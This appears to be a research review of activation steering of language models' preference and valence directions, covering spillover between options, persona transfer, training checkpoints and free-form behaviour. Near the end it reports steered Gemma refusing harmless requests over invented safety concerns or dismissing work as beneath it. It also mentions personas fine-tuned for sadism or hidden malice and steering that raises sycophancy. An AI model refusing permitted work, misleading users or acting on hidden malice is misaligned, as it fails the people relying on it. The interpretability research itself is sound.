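No published study seems to have carried out this test. Gilg and colleagues removed their preference vector from Gemma's activations but did not remove a valence direction from the vector itself. The materials for the test exist, because Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built a valence vector for the same model from first-person passages about states such as serenity and dread. When they attached it to otherwise meaningless places, it had no robust effect on Gemma's later choices, so the preference vector may do something that a valence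 vector does not. But they steered at L31, well above the layer where the preference vector works best. A fair comparison would require rebuilding their vector at L23 and adding it over the tasks' own tokens.

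## Changing the value of one option, and what else changes with it

Most steering experiments on choice measure only how often a model picks the steered option. A stricter test is to edit the value of one option and then check the model's choices between many pairs of options. Suppose a researcher raises the value of "You receive a kayak". If the model uses that value, it should choose the kayak more often over every alternative, and a voucher for a kayak should become more attractive too. Its choices between a parrot and a mug should stay the same. An edit that only draws attention to the kayak, or makes the model generally more agreeable, is unlikely to produce this whole pattern.

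Steering the entire prompt along the direction is less informative than steering one option, because it leaves the difference between the options unchanged. If the choice doesn't shift, that result can't show whether the model uses the direction or ignores it.

### Which changes an edit justifies

An edit can spread to other options because of what they mean or cause, or merely because they resemble the edited one. The two kinds of spillover predict different changes. In this invented example, the researcher raises "You receive a kayak" by 1.0:

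| Option | Spread by meaning or cause | Spread by similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| You have a 50% chance of receiving a kayak | +0.5 | nearly +1.0 |
| You receive a narrow boat with a double-bladed paddle | nearly +1.0 | small rise |
| Someone steals your kayak | fall | rise |
| You receive a mug | no change | small rise |

The figure of 0.5 follows from the expected utility property, as Mazeika and colleagues define it. A lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If a lottery gives an outcome with probability p, raising that outcome's utility by δ therefore raises the lottery's utility by pδ.

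Whether a change in another option's value is justified also depends on the purpose of the edit. If the researcher means to make the model value paddling more, the value of canoes should rise along with that of kayaks, but it need not rise if she means to change only the value of kayaks. She should therefore write down the changes she expects before making the edit.

Researchers who edit facts in language models have a similar problem. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that an edited fact implies "ripple effects". If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, that person's siblings should now include Prince, and the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should also change, because Prince founded it. Prince's mother should stay the same. Across a benchmark of 5,000 edits, the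 methods they tested usually changed the target fact but often failed to update the facts that follow from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

Consequences that involve another subject are especially hard for editing methods. *SUIT* (2025) reports that three methods, tested on 100 edits from this benchmark, all scored zero on questions like the one about the record label's founder.

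*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured justified and unjustified changes separately. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, on average 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but the edits also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. One method, AlphaEdit, would have looked good in a test of only the intended changes, where it did better than average, but it did worst of all on the second measure.

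Similarity inside the model may explain much of this. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, computed each fact's gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to make that fact's answer more likely. The more closely the gradients of two related facts aligned, the better an edit to one carried over to the other, with correlations of up to 0.85. But after an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria", which contradicts the edit. The stolen kayak example is the equivalent test for values.

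Logic constrains preferences less than it constrains facts. A model could like kayaks and be indifferent to kayak vouchers without contradicting itself, so if the edit made kayaks more attractive but not the vouchers, that would be only moderate evidence against its having changed a value. If the edit also made the theft more attractive, that would be much harder to explain as an effect on value.

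### Anchors

Fitted utilities are relative, so it is easy to find spillover where there is none. Suppose the utilities of ten options average zero, and one rises by 1.0 while the others stay the same. Re-centring the new utilities to average zero subtracts 0.1 from each. The edited option then appears to have risen by only 0.9, and the other nine appear to have fallen by 0.1.

Rescaling adds another distortion. If the ten utilities start with mean 0 and variance 1, raising one option's utility from 1.5 to 2.5 increases the variance to 1.39. Dividing by the new standard deviation then shrinks every gap between the other options by 15%, even though the model's choices between them have not changed.

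The researcher can solve this by including anchors, which are options she never edits and that have no obvious connection with the edited ones. She fits their utilities before the edit and holds them fixed in every later fit. One anchor fixes the zero point, and two anchors with different utilities also fix the scale. She should check that choices between the anchors have not changed after the edit. If the edit raised every option's utility equally, she could not detect this from the anchors, but it would not affect any choice either.

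Comparisons with anchors also test whether the edit acts like a change in utility. In the earlier example, the parrot, kayak and mug had mean utilities of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Raising the kayak to 1.5 should increase its win rate from 16% to 50% against the parrot and from 84% to 98% against the mug. If the kayak gained against the mug but not against the parrot, no single new utility for the kayak would fit both results.

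With only two options, a rise in one option's value looks the same as a fall in the other's. Gilg and colleagues steered a single task, which shifted choices roughly half as much as steering both, but they compared it only with the other task in the same prompt. If the other task comes later, its tokens can attend to the steered ones, so its value may have changed as well.

### A matrix of edits

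To measure spillover systematically, a researcher can edit each option in turn and measure the utility of every option after each edit. Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in option j's utility, relative to the anchors, when she edits option i. The diagonal entries Sᵢᵢ show how well each edit worked, and Sᵢⱼ/Sᵢᵢ is the spillover onto option j per unit of change in option i.

Spillover between two options can be justified in one direction but not the other. Raising the value of a kayak should raise the value of a voucher for one, but printing the voucher on nicer paper should not make the kayak more attractive. Similarity is the same in both directions, so comparing Sᵢⱼ with Sⱼᵢ can help separate justified spillover from spillover caused by similarity.

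In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built a matrix like this for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and concision, in three open-weight models. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a reliable side effect, while random directions had almost no effect. Among pairs where each behaviour reliably affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so a low cosine between two options' directions would not show that editing one leaves the other unchanged.

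Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in their matrix. They steered every token, so unsurprisingly one broad change affected many behaviours. Editing a single option should have a much narrower effect. If one pattern similarly dominated a matrix of utilities, that would suggest the edit had changed something more general than that option's value.

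In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed internal features of two small models and compared the side effects with predictions from a fitted causal graph of which values influence which. They used questionnaires to measure 17 values, including religious and aesthetic ones. In Llama-3-8B, 74% of the values that should have changed according to the graph did so, compared with 46% of the others. In Gemma-2B, the figures were much closer, at 57% and 51%.

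These rates count any difference in a questionnaire score as a change, so random variation inflates them. The graph was also based on how the same models responded to steering under other roles, so its predictions show which values are likely to change, not which changes would be justified. When Kang and colleagues used a graph that GPT-4o drew from a theory of human values, the values it predicted would change did so less often than the others in both models (43% against 53% in Gemma and 49% against 55% in Llama). Most of the spillover therefore does not seem to follow the connections people would expect.

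With 20 options, there are 380 possible spillovers from one option to another. Testing each at the 5% significance level would produce about 19 false positives if none were real, so the researcher has to correct for the number of tests, as Ong and colleagues did. The combined effect of several edits may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that steering several values at once could lower a value that the researchers were trying to raise.

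Steering only an option's own tokens cannot change the model's choices in prompts that leave that option out, because those prompts contain no edit. To measure spillover onto choices between other options, the researcher has to edit something that affects those choices, such as the weights or an earlier part of the conversation.

### Editing a preference through the weights

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) come closest to editing the value of one option. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick a different word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. On average, the models picked their word 88% of the time after training, up from 27%.

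They then took readings along a "value axis", which they had built to track whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. When the preferred word appeared in ordinary sentences, training raised the reading on it about 25 times as much as on the other 49 words. Training thus had little effect on unrelated words by this measure. However, the words were arbitrary objects, so the comparison doesn't show whether the change carried over to words related to the preferred one.

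The training did affect how models wrote code, though there was no obvious reason it should. When Jiang and colleagues told a model to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Other words did not have this effect, and words that a model had learned to avoid had the opposite one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that preferred words make the model more confident in its solution. If so, the training changed more than the model's preference for picking certain words.

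Jiang and colleagues also steered single options in a model without this training. Pushing a word's tokens in the prompt along the value axis did not make the model pick that word more often. Pushing them along a different axis, based on the contrast between text before and after the user's first approval, raised the word's selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. The researchers asked the model which item "stands out", so the push may have made the word more noticeable without making it more valuable. Without the selection rates for the other options, we also can't tell whether they all fell equally.

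Broader fine-tuning gives even less information about single options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a chosen tolerance for risk into a model, and Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Both methods change many utilities at once, and the researchers want the change to generalise.

An experiment on sports teams shows why an edit should be compared with one in the opposite direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal US states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political ratings changed, but in similar ways. If the team preferences had spread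 to politics, the ratings should have moved apart. The training may instead have taught both models to express opinions, or made them less coherent, since they often gave contradictory or irrelevant reasons for their ratings.

Spillover can also come from the way a model writes its answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and changed the activation of one neuron. In all 18 versions of the prompt, numbers beginning with 2 became less likely relative to numbers beginning with 1. The model writes one digit at a time, so the probabilities of numbers with the same first digit tend to change together. This explains only part of the effect, because 17 also became less likely relative to 15, which also begins with 1. Asking the model to answer with a letter, and randomising which letter each option gets, avoids this kind of spillover.

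### Two meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser made their edit earlier in the conversation, before measuring the choice. They used zones with arbitrary labels such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", so a model should have no reason to prefer one over another. In each session, the model visited two zones six times each and wrote a few sentences about every visit. They randomly picked one of the two zones as the conditioned zone, which received the valence vector. At the end, with steering off, they asked the model which zone it would continue in.

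In their first experiment, Berg and Kaiser steered the model while it wrote about the conditioned zone. Positive steering produced more pleasant descriptions and made the model more likely to choose that zone. However, the descriptions were still in the conversation, so the model could have been responding to its own words. When Berg and Kaiser ran the same text through the model again without steering, the text still shifted the choice.

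Their second experiment ruled out this explanation. The model wrote all the passages without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again and added the vector only over the turns about the conditioned zone. The visible text was the same at every dose and steering was off when the model chose, so the effect could only come from the keys and values in the KV cache.

They measured the choice by its margin,

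m = log P(conditioned zone) − log P(other zone),

and subtracted the margin for the same text without steering. In OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the difference rose steadily with the dose. In one session, the margin went from 1.78 without steering to 3.53 at the full positive dose, so the odds in favour of the conditioned zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The model would have chosen that zone either way, which shows how a margin can reveal an effect that the answer alone would hide.

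Twenty-four random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser also built directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow. These are better controls than random directions because they carry meaning and usually shifted the model's descriptions as intended. In the five of seven models that showed a clear valence effect, they moved the choice less than valence did. Some shifted the choice the same way whether the push was positive or negative, as if the model were reacting to the steering itself.

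The researchers then asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown one with the original question. This rules out the possibility that the intervention only promoted a label or made a zone more salient, which the experiments on Gemma's preference vector do not rule out.

The edit also seems to have left the models' memory of the zones mostly intact. Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat an earlier passage word for word, and in five of the seven, accuracy stayed broadly the same as the dose increased. Positive steering still favoured the conditioned zone in all seven models without a description, when each turn contained only the zone's label and an empty reply, although in Gemma-3-27B some random directions had effects at least as large.

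The zone experiments are good evidence that a model can store a value for one option and use it later. They are a limited test of spillover, because the margin compares only two zones. The turns about the two zones alternated in random order, so later passages about the other zone could attend to steered ones. That zone's value could therefore have changed too. Two more zones, visited in the same conversation without steering, would work as anchors. The model's choices between them should not depend on the dose.

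### Whose preference changes

Berg and Kaiser measured one kind of spillover, from one visitor to another. They rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model, steered the passages about one zone, and asked the model for its own choice. Steering Maya's visits had 1.08 times the effect of steering the model's own visits in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 times in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 times in Llama-3.1-8B.

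These ratios depend on the wording of the question. They were 1.11, 1.20 and 0.69 when the prompt stated that the model would be sent to one of the zones. Berg and Kaiser conclude that no model consistently gives more weight to its own visits. This conclusion is less clear for Llama, where the ratio was below 1 in five of the six versions of the question and as low as 0.64.

They also put both visitors in the same conversation. Steering Maya's visits then affected the model's own choice somewhat less than steering the model's visits did (0.88 times as much in OLMo and 0.80 times in Qwen). Steering Maya's visits had the larger effect on the model's prediction of Maya's choice. In OLMo, random directions also had a larger effect when the steered visits belonged to the one choosing, so part of this difference may come from a general tendency to give the chooser's own visits more weight.

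Berg and Kaiser then asked the model to predict the choice of Sam, who had never been to either zone. Steering moved these predictions at least as much as it moved the model's own choice. They conclude that the value is mainly attached to the zone, so it affects the choices the model predicts for other people as well as its own.

Whether this spillover is justified depends on what the vector changed. If it made the zone seem pleasant, it would be reasonable to predict that Maya would prefer that zone too. The spillover to Sam is harder to justify, because Sam knows nothing about the zones and has no basis for choosing between them. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model may be failing to keep track of what Sam knows.

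The same ambiguity could affect the preference vector. Gilg and colleagues take it to encode how good a task is for the model itself, but adding it over a task might instead make the task seem attractive to anyone. An experimenter could test this by steering two tasks in opposite directions and asking Gemma which one a stranger with different tastes would choose. If that prediction shifted as much as Gemma's own choice, the vector would represent something broader than Gemma's preferences.

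### Spillover across fitted utilities

No study yet appears to have edited one option's value and measured how the fitted utilities of other options change. Berg and Kaiser suggest extending their design from meaningless zones to tasks and outcomes, which would make such a study possible. The model could first read descriptions of 20 outcomes, with the preference vector added only while it reads one of them, and then choose between pairs with steering off. Comparing every outcome with five anchors in both orders, for each of the 20 edits, would take 20 × 20 × 5 × 2 = 4,000 prompts. Repeating the edits with the opposite sign would double that to 8,000, fewer than the 8,965 pairs that Mazeika and colleagues used for a single set of utilities.

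The outcomes should include some that are worded like the edited one but unrelated to it in value, and some that are related in value but worded differently. If the vector changes a value that the model uses, positive and negative edits should have opposite effects on the related outcomes and almost no effect on those that are similar only in wording. The order of the descriptions should also vary, because the model can attend to the edited outcome when it reads later outcomes but not earlier ones.

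## Other personas, other models and stages of training

Most of the causal evidence so far comes from Gemma-3-27B in its default role as a helpful assistant. A direction that controls choices in that setting might have no effect under another persona, in another model, or at an earlier stage of training.

### From the assistant to other characters

Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities under about fifteen persona prompts and kept six that gave it clearly different preferences. The six are Aura, the evil persona, a mathematician who wants problems with a definite answer, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian who wants whatever nobody else would pick, and a slacker who wants the task that takes the least effort.

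The evil persona is the hardest case, because its utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the default assistant's. If the assistant's probe still tracked the assistant's utilities when Gemma played the evil persona, its predictions would have about the same correlation with the evil persona's utilities. The actual correlation was 0.243. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to each of seven characters and applied it to the other six. In all 42 pairings, the probe predicted the new character's utilities better than the original character's utilities did.

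The improvement is clear, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Across the 30 pairings that leave out the assistant, a probe's predictions also correlated more strongly with the utilities of the character used for fitting (0.67 on average) than with those of the character Gemma was playing (0.43). A probe fitted on the mathematician and applied to the slacker therefore tends to rank tasks more as the mathematician would than as the slacker would.

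The result for the evil persona also depends on the probe. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of −0.16 with the same character's utilities for a probe that read a different token and layer. A probe fitted to a milder villain reached 0.68. Gemma's activations therefore contain a good deal of linearly readable information about what the evil persona prefers, and the assistant's probe misses much of it. In the abstract for the conference version of their paper, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version, they claim only that some preference information transfers, which fits these numbers better.

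Steering transfers across personas much better than prediction does. Steering the two tasks in opposite directions along the assistant's preference vector produced an average swing of about 0.90 under the six prompted personas. For the evil persona, then, activation along the vector predicts little of what the model prefers, but steering along it almost completely controls the choice. This is close to the pattern expected of a direction that can change choices when steered but normally has no effect on them.

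A less sceptical explanation is that a new persona may change the correlations between activations that the probe's weights rely on to cancel noise. The probe's reading would then become unreliable even if the evil persona used the same underlying signal as the assistant. Steering the evil persona at a natural dose could test this. If its choices still shift, the direction probably plays some part in its unsteered choices too.

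### The obedience objection

A persona prompt describes a character's preferences, so steering might only make Gemma follow that prompt more closely. This would explain why one vector works for characters with opposite tastes, since following the prompt leads to different choices for each character.

Gilg and colleagues' best reply comes from pairs with one harmful and one benign task. If a positive push made the evil persona more obedient to its prompt, it should choose the harmful task whichever task the researchers pushed up. Instead, it chose the benign task when they pushed that one up, although its prompt states that constructive tasks disgust it. The default assistant, which has no persona prompt to obey, would also take on a harmful task when they pushed that task up.

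They also point out that they fitted the probe without any persona prompt, so the fitting didn't reward detecting obedience to such a prompt. They grant that this is an argument, not evidence, because a signal for obedience could still correlate with the assistant's preferences. Moving the evil persona's prompt to an earlier message narrowed the swing only slightly, but the prompt was still in the conversation for the model to obey.

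These replies do not rule out a narrower version of the objection, that adding the vector over a task's tokens could mark that task as the one the instructions call for. The evil persona would then choose a benign task because it seemed to have been instructed to do that task. This would also explain why an order to lie was enough by itself to reverse the probe's ranking of true and false statements.

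An experimenter could separate the two by giving the character an order that conflicts with its tastes. Suppose the prompt describes a character who loves mathematics and hates poetry, but says it must take the poetry task. Gemma should then choose the poetry task. If the probe still scores the mathematics problem higher, it is tracking taste. If it scores the poetry task higher, it is tracking something closer to obedience.

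### Personas trained into the weights

Fine-tuning can give a model a character without a persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues took eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to be, for example, sarcastic, remorseful or loving. They fitted a probe to the ordinary chat model and applied it to each version, using the best of five layers. For all eleven, the probe predicted the character's utilities better than the ordinary model's utilities did. Its advantage was largest for a version trained to hide malice in advice that looks helpful.

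These results also count against the broad form of the obedience objection, since the characters had no persona prompt to obey. But the probe transferred much less well to a sadistic persona that Gilg and colleagues trained into Qwen-3.5-122B with 1,485 examples. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task 78% of the time and scored almost as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.94 with the assistant's utilities but −0.10 with the sadist's. A probe fitted to the sadist had a correlation of 0.71 with the sadist's utilities and 0.05 with the assistant's.

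| Character | Model | Correlation between its utilities and the assistant's | Correlation between the assistant's probe and its utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| evil, by prompt | Gemma-3-27B | −0.146 | 0.243 |
| hidden malice, by fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| sadist, by fine-tuning and prompt | Qwen-3.5-122B | not reported | −0.10 |

Gilg and colleagues compare the Qwen result with the correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 that are typical of prompted personas on Gemma. The evil persona is a fairer comparison because it also reverses the assistant's preferences, and there the probe reached a correlation of only 0.243. In the first two rows of the table, the probe's correlation is 0.39 higher than the correlation between the two sets of utilities. The improvement would be the same on Qwen if the sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.49 with the assistant's. A correlation that low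 is possible, since the sadist ranks harmful requests among its favourite tasks and mathematics last. The actual correlation is missing, so we can't tell how badly the transfer failed.

The Qwen experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either, because the sadist also had a persona prompt when the researchers measured its utilities and fitted its probe. Giving the original Qwen the same prompt would show how much of the failure comes from the change in weights and how much from the character or the model.

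All these tests of fine-tuned characters measure how well a probe predicts choices. With the evil persona, a vector could control choices that it predicted poorly, so the assistant's vector might still steer a fine-tuned character whose choices the assistant's probe fails to predict.

### Why steering failed on Qwen

Probes can also predict utilities well in other large models. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of 0.915 for a probe on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. On Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues report 0.946 at the layer with the best probe, compared with 0.874 at the layer they steered in Gemma. But steering Qwen at that layer produced a swing of only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma at the same strength.

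This was a pilot with ten task pairs. If each pair contributed one independent answer at each end of the range, the standard error of the swing would be about 0.22. Repeated sampling would reduce this, but the pilot still can't distinguish a swing of 0.06 from no effect. It does rule out an effect like Gemma's at the six layers the researchers tried, where swings ranged from −0.05 to 0.06.

Those six layers may have been the wrong ones. Steering worked best on Gemma between L17 and L26, which is 27% to 42% of the way through the model. In Qwen's 48 layers, that range is about L13 to L20, but the pilot tested L12 and then skipped to L24. Gilg and colleagues also tried much stronger steering, up to twice the typical norm of the residual stream, and the swing never exceeded 0.17. However, they tried this only at L38, which is 79% of the way through, and steering had stopped working on Gemma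 by that depth too. The effective layers may not be at the same relative depth in both models, but a sweep from L13 to L20 is the obvious next experiment.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture could be responsible. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router scores the experts by computing Rh, where h is the residual stream and R is a matrix with one row per expert. Adding cw to h just before the router changes these scores by cRw, so steering a task's tokens may send them to experts that would not normally process them.

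In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that steering methods designed for ordinary models recovered much of their effect on a mixture-of-experts model when the original routing was held fixed. Their own method removes the part of the steering vector that the router responds to, then corrects the routing in selected later layers. Across six mixture-of-experts models, it raised average accuracy on a truthfulness test from 41.0% to 58.6%, and the success rate for replacing one fact with another from 16.8% to 96.3%.

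Zhang and colleagues didn't study choices between tasks or this version of Qwen, but their method could test the router's role directly. If Qwen's choices began to follow the steering once its routing was held fixed, the router would probably be the reason they hadn't before. At a steering strength of 0.05, Qwen refused 12% to 20% of the time, three to four times as often as Gemma usually did, which is some sign that steering disturbed the model.

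The other explanations are harder to assess. Steering a single layer can't be the whole problem, since one layer was enough for Gemma, which has more layers than Qwen. Qwen might spread the relevant information over more directions or rebuild it in later layers. Steering several layers at once would help to test this. The probe's weights may also be a poor direction for steering.

Scale is another possible explanation. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may compress the preferences of all its personas into shared directions, while a larger one keeps them separate. This could explain why the assistant's probe failed on the sadist, but not why the assistant's own direction failed to steer the assistant.

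Larger models aren't generally immune to steering. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a direction for pain in every model it tested. Without steering, the larger models almost never chose options that would harm the user. Steering along the pain direction made them choose such options far more often than steering along random directions did. But one of these larger models had 32 billion parameters, which is much closer to Gemma's size than to Qwen's.

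### Valence steering in seven models

Berg and Kaiser attached a valence vector to one of two meaningless zones and asked the model to choose between them. The vector clearly affected choices in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Valence steering therefore had no robust effect in the one model where utility steering almost completely controlled choices. Expert routing can't explain the weak result in Qwen3-32B, because it is not a mixture-of-experts model.

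Both exceptions still showed some effect of valence. Berg and Kaiser also combined the effect on which zone the model would continue in with the reversed effect on which zone it would avoid. By this measure, valence had a larger effect in all seven models than the strongest of 24 random directions. In Qwen3-32B, the effect came entirely from the question about which zone to avoid. In Gemma, it shrank at the largest doses, and the model tended to disfavor a zone after any kind of steering.

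The choice of layer might explain the difference on Gemma. Berg and Kaiser steered every model at its middle layer. In Gemma that is L31, above the L17–L26 window where utility steering works best, so steering there may come too late. But that window comes from two tasks in a single message, and Gemma may process places from earlier in a conversation differently. The middle layer also wasn't too late in the five models with a clear effect.

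The doses also differed. The full dose for Gemma was 0.15 of the typical length of the residual stream, compared with at most 0.06 in the main utility experiments, though this comparison is rough because the two teams average that length differently. A push as large as Gemma's may disturb the model whatever its direction, which would explain why random directions affected its choices between zones but not its choices between tasks.

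Adding the preference vector itself over a zone would help separate these explanations. If it worked at L23 but not at L31, the layer would matter. If it failed at both, the design of the zone experiment would be a more likely explanation for the difference than the choice between valence and utility.

### When choice comes to depend on valence

Berg and Kaiser also asked when this dependence arises in training. They used four checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, which are copies of the model saved after successive stages:

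- the base model, trained to continue text;
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies;
- the model after direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies;
- the final model, after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The final model wrote descriptions of the zones while it was being steered, in 80 conversations. Each checkpoint then processed the same text with and without hidden steering, and Berg and Kaiser measured how steeply the choice margin rose with the dose. The slope was close to zero in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning. It rose mainly during preference optimisation and fell slightly in the final stage.

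The valence direction hardly changed between the base model and the final model. Vectors built separately from each had a cosine similarity of 0.995, and the slopes were essentially the same whether each checkpoint used its own vector or the final model's. The base model already distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant passages along this direction, but its choices barely depend on it. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg also found their pain direction in both base and instruction-tuned models.

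Berg and Kaiser conclude that preference optimisation uses an existing representation of valence. The high cosine similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because later training may barely change the average activations on ordinary passages for any concept. Comparing their control vectors, such as indoor versus outdoor, across the checkpoints would show whether valence is unusually stable.

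The increase in slope also has less specific explanations. The base model hardly favoured the zone with the more pleasant visible description either, and the effect of that text grew over the same stages. The base model may not have treated the final question as a request to choose. Preference optimisation could also make the model more confident in all its answers. If it tripled the log-odds of every answer, the slope would triple too, without any new connection between valence and choice.

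A factual question would be a useful control. The experimenter could ask each checkpoint which zone had a fireplace and measure how much the margin for the correct answer grows during training. If that margin grew as much as the effect of valence, better question-answering or greater confidence would be enough to explain the result. If the effect of valence grew much more, preference optimisation would probably have changed how the model uses valence in particular.

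There appears to be no independent replication of the OLMo result. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) offers a distant parallel. It tested the smaller OLMo-2 7B for advice that neglects the user's goal. The rate of one such failure was 52.3% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 13.8% after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation can therefore change behaviour that supervised fine-tuning left unchanged, but this behaviour has no established connection with valence.

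The utility direction may develop differently from OLMo's valence vector. Fine-tuning Qwen to adopt a sadistic persona left the assistant's probe almost useless, whereas the valence vector persisted through three further stages of training. Part of this contrast may come from how the two vectors are built. The valence vector is a difference between average activations, which can stay the same even when the noise that a probe's weights cancel changes. Repeating the task-choice experiment on the four OLMo checkpoints would show whether utility steering also starts to work mainly after preference optimisation.

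## From forced choices to free-form and agentic behaviour

In nearly all of these experiments, the model had to pick one of two options the experimenter gave it. People mostly use language models in other ways, such as asking for advice or an essay, or giving an agent a goal and letting it decide what to do. A direction could control forced choices almost completely and still have no effect on what the model does in these cases.

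### What the choice format supplies

A pairwise prompt supplies both the options and a place for the answer, so the model only has to read two descriptions and pick a label. The preference vector might affect only that step. If a user asks Gemma-3-27B for help with an algebra problem and mentions no alternative, there is no label to pick, so a vector that only affects picking a label would have no effect. But if the vector represents how much the model values the task, it could still affect whether the model accepts the request, how well it does the work and what it says about the task.

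*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises evaluations that depend on binary forced choices, because they mix up the effect of the question's format with the model's preference. Steering research has the same weakness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate steering on multiple-choice questions and have studied open-ended text much less. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that steering needs to change one answer token in multiple choice, but in free text its effect has to last for the whole response.

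A test of whether a direction carries over from forced choices should meet four conditions:

- The direction and the layer stay the same, since a new direction may work through a different mechanism.
- The researcher fixes the steering strength in advance. Otherwise she can try many strengths and report the most striking text.
- The outcome includes something the model does. A vector that promotes cheerful words makes any text look more positive, whatever the model prefers.
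- Someone checks that the replies are coherent. A forced choice can hide disruption, because even a badly disturbed model usually scores one label above the other.

### From multiple-choice items to free text

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) comes closest to meeting all four. Raj studied seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The steering vectors were average differences between activations on opposite answers. Raj chose the layer using two-option questions, then chose the strength that worked best on them without lowering scores on three general tests by more than a set amount. With these settings fixed, steering raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 on new two-option questions, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection.

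Raj then applied the frozen settings to open-ended prompts for three of the behaviours, with 24 prompts for each. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which ones came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

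Only sycophancy carried over in both directions. Steering could reduce refusals but not increase them, and hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered, which looks more like disruption than control. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of three replies because at least one reply in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. The same settings lowered accuracy on a test of school mathematics by about 10 percentage points on average, although most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

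These behaviours are traits, not preferences between tasks, and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings. Still, although the forced-choice results were about as reliable as such results get, they predicted the free-text results for only one behaviour in three. Gemma's swing from 1% to 99% is therefore weak evidence about what the preference vector does in ordinary conversation.

Two other studies help explain the uneven transfer. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that steering also works on open-ended questions, but with new vectors built from open-ended answers. So free text can be steerable even when a vector built from multiple-choice questions fails. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds that transfer between tasks depends on how naturally the steered trait fits the new task. A preference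 for a task is natural to express when accepting or declining that task, but there may be no obvious way to express it in a reply about something else.

### Open-ended steering on Gemma

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma with the preference vector on open-ended prompts such as "tell me about yourself" and simple requests for help. Without steering, it cooperated. At a strength of −0.05, it refused harmless requests and cited invented safety concerns. At +0.05, it asserted preferences of its own and turned down some work as beneath it. When asked to rate its willingness on a ten-point scale, it answered 0 at the negative end of the steering range and 12 at the positive end.

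The researchers conclude that the vector encodes a positive or negative stance. They answer the objection that it only makes the model more obedient by noting that Gemma declined requests at both extremes. This reasonably answers a simple version of the objection. However, the refusals at the positive extreme don't fit a simple increase in preference either, because a model that valued a task more should be more willing to do it. If the steering covers every token, it raises the value of the request, the model's description of itself and everything it has written so far. The result looks more like a change in the character's self-regard than in its liking for the task.

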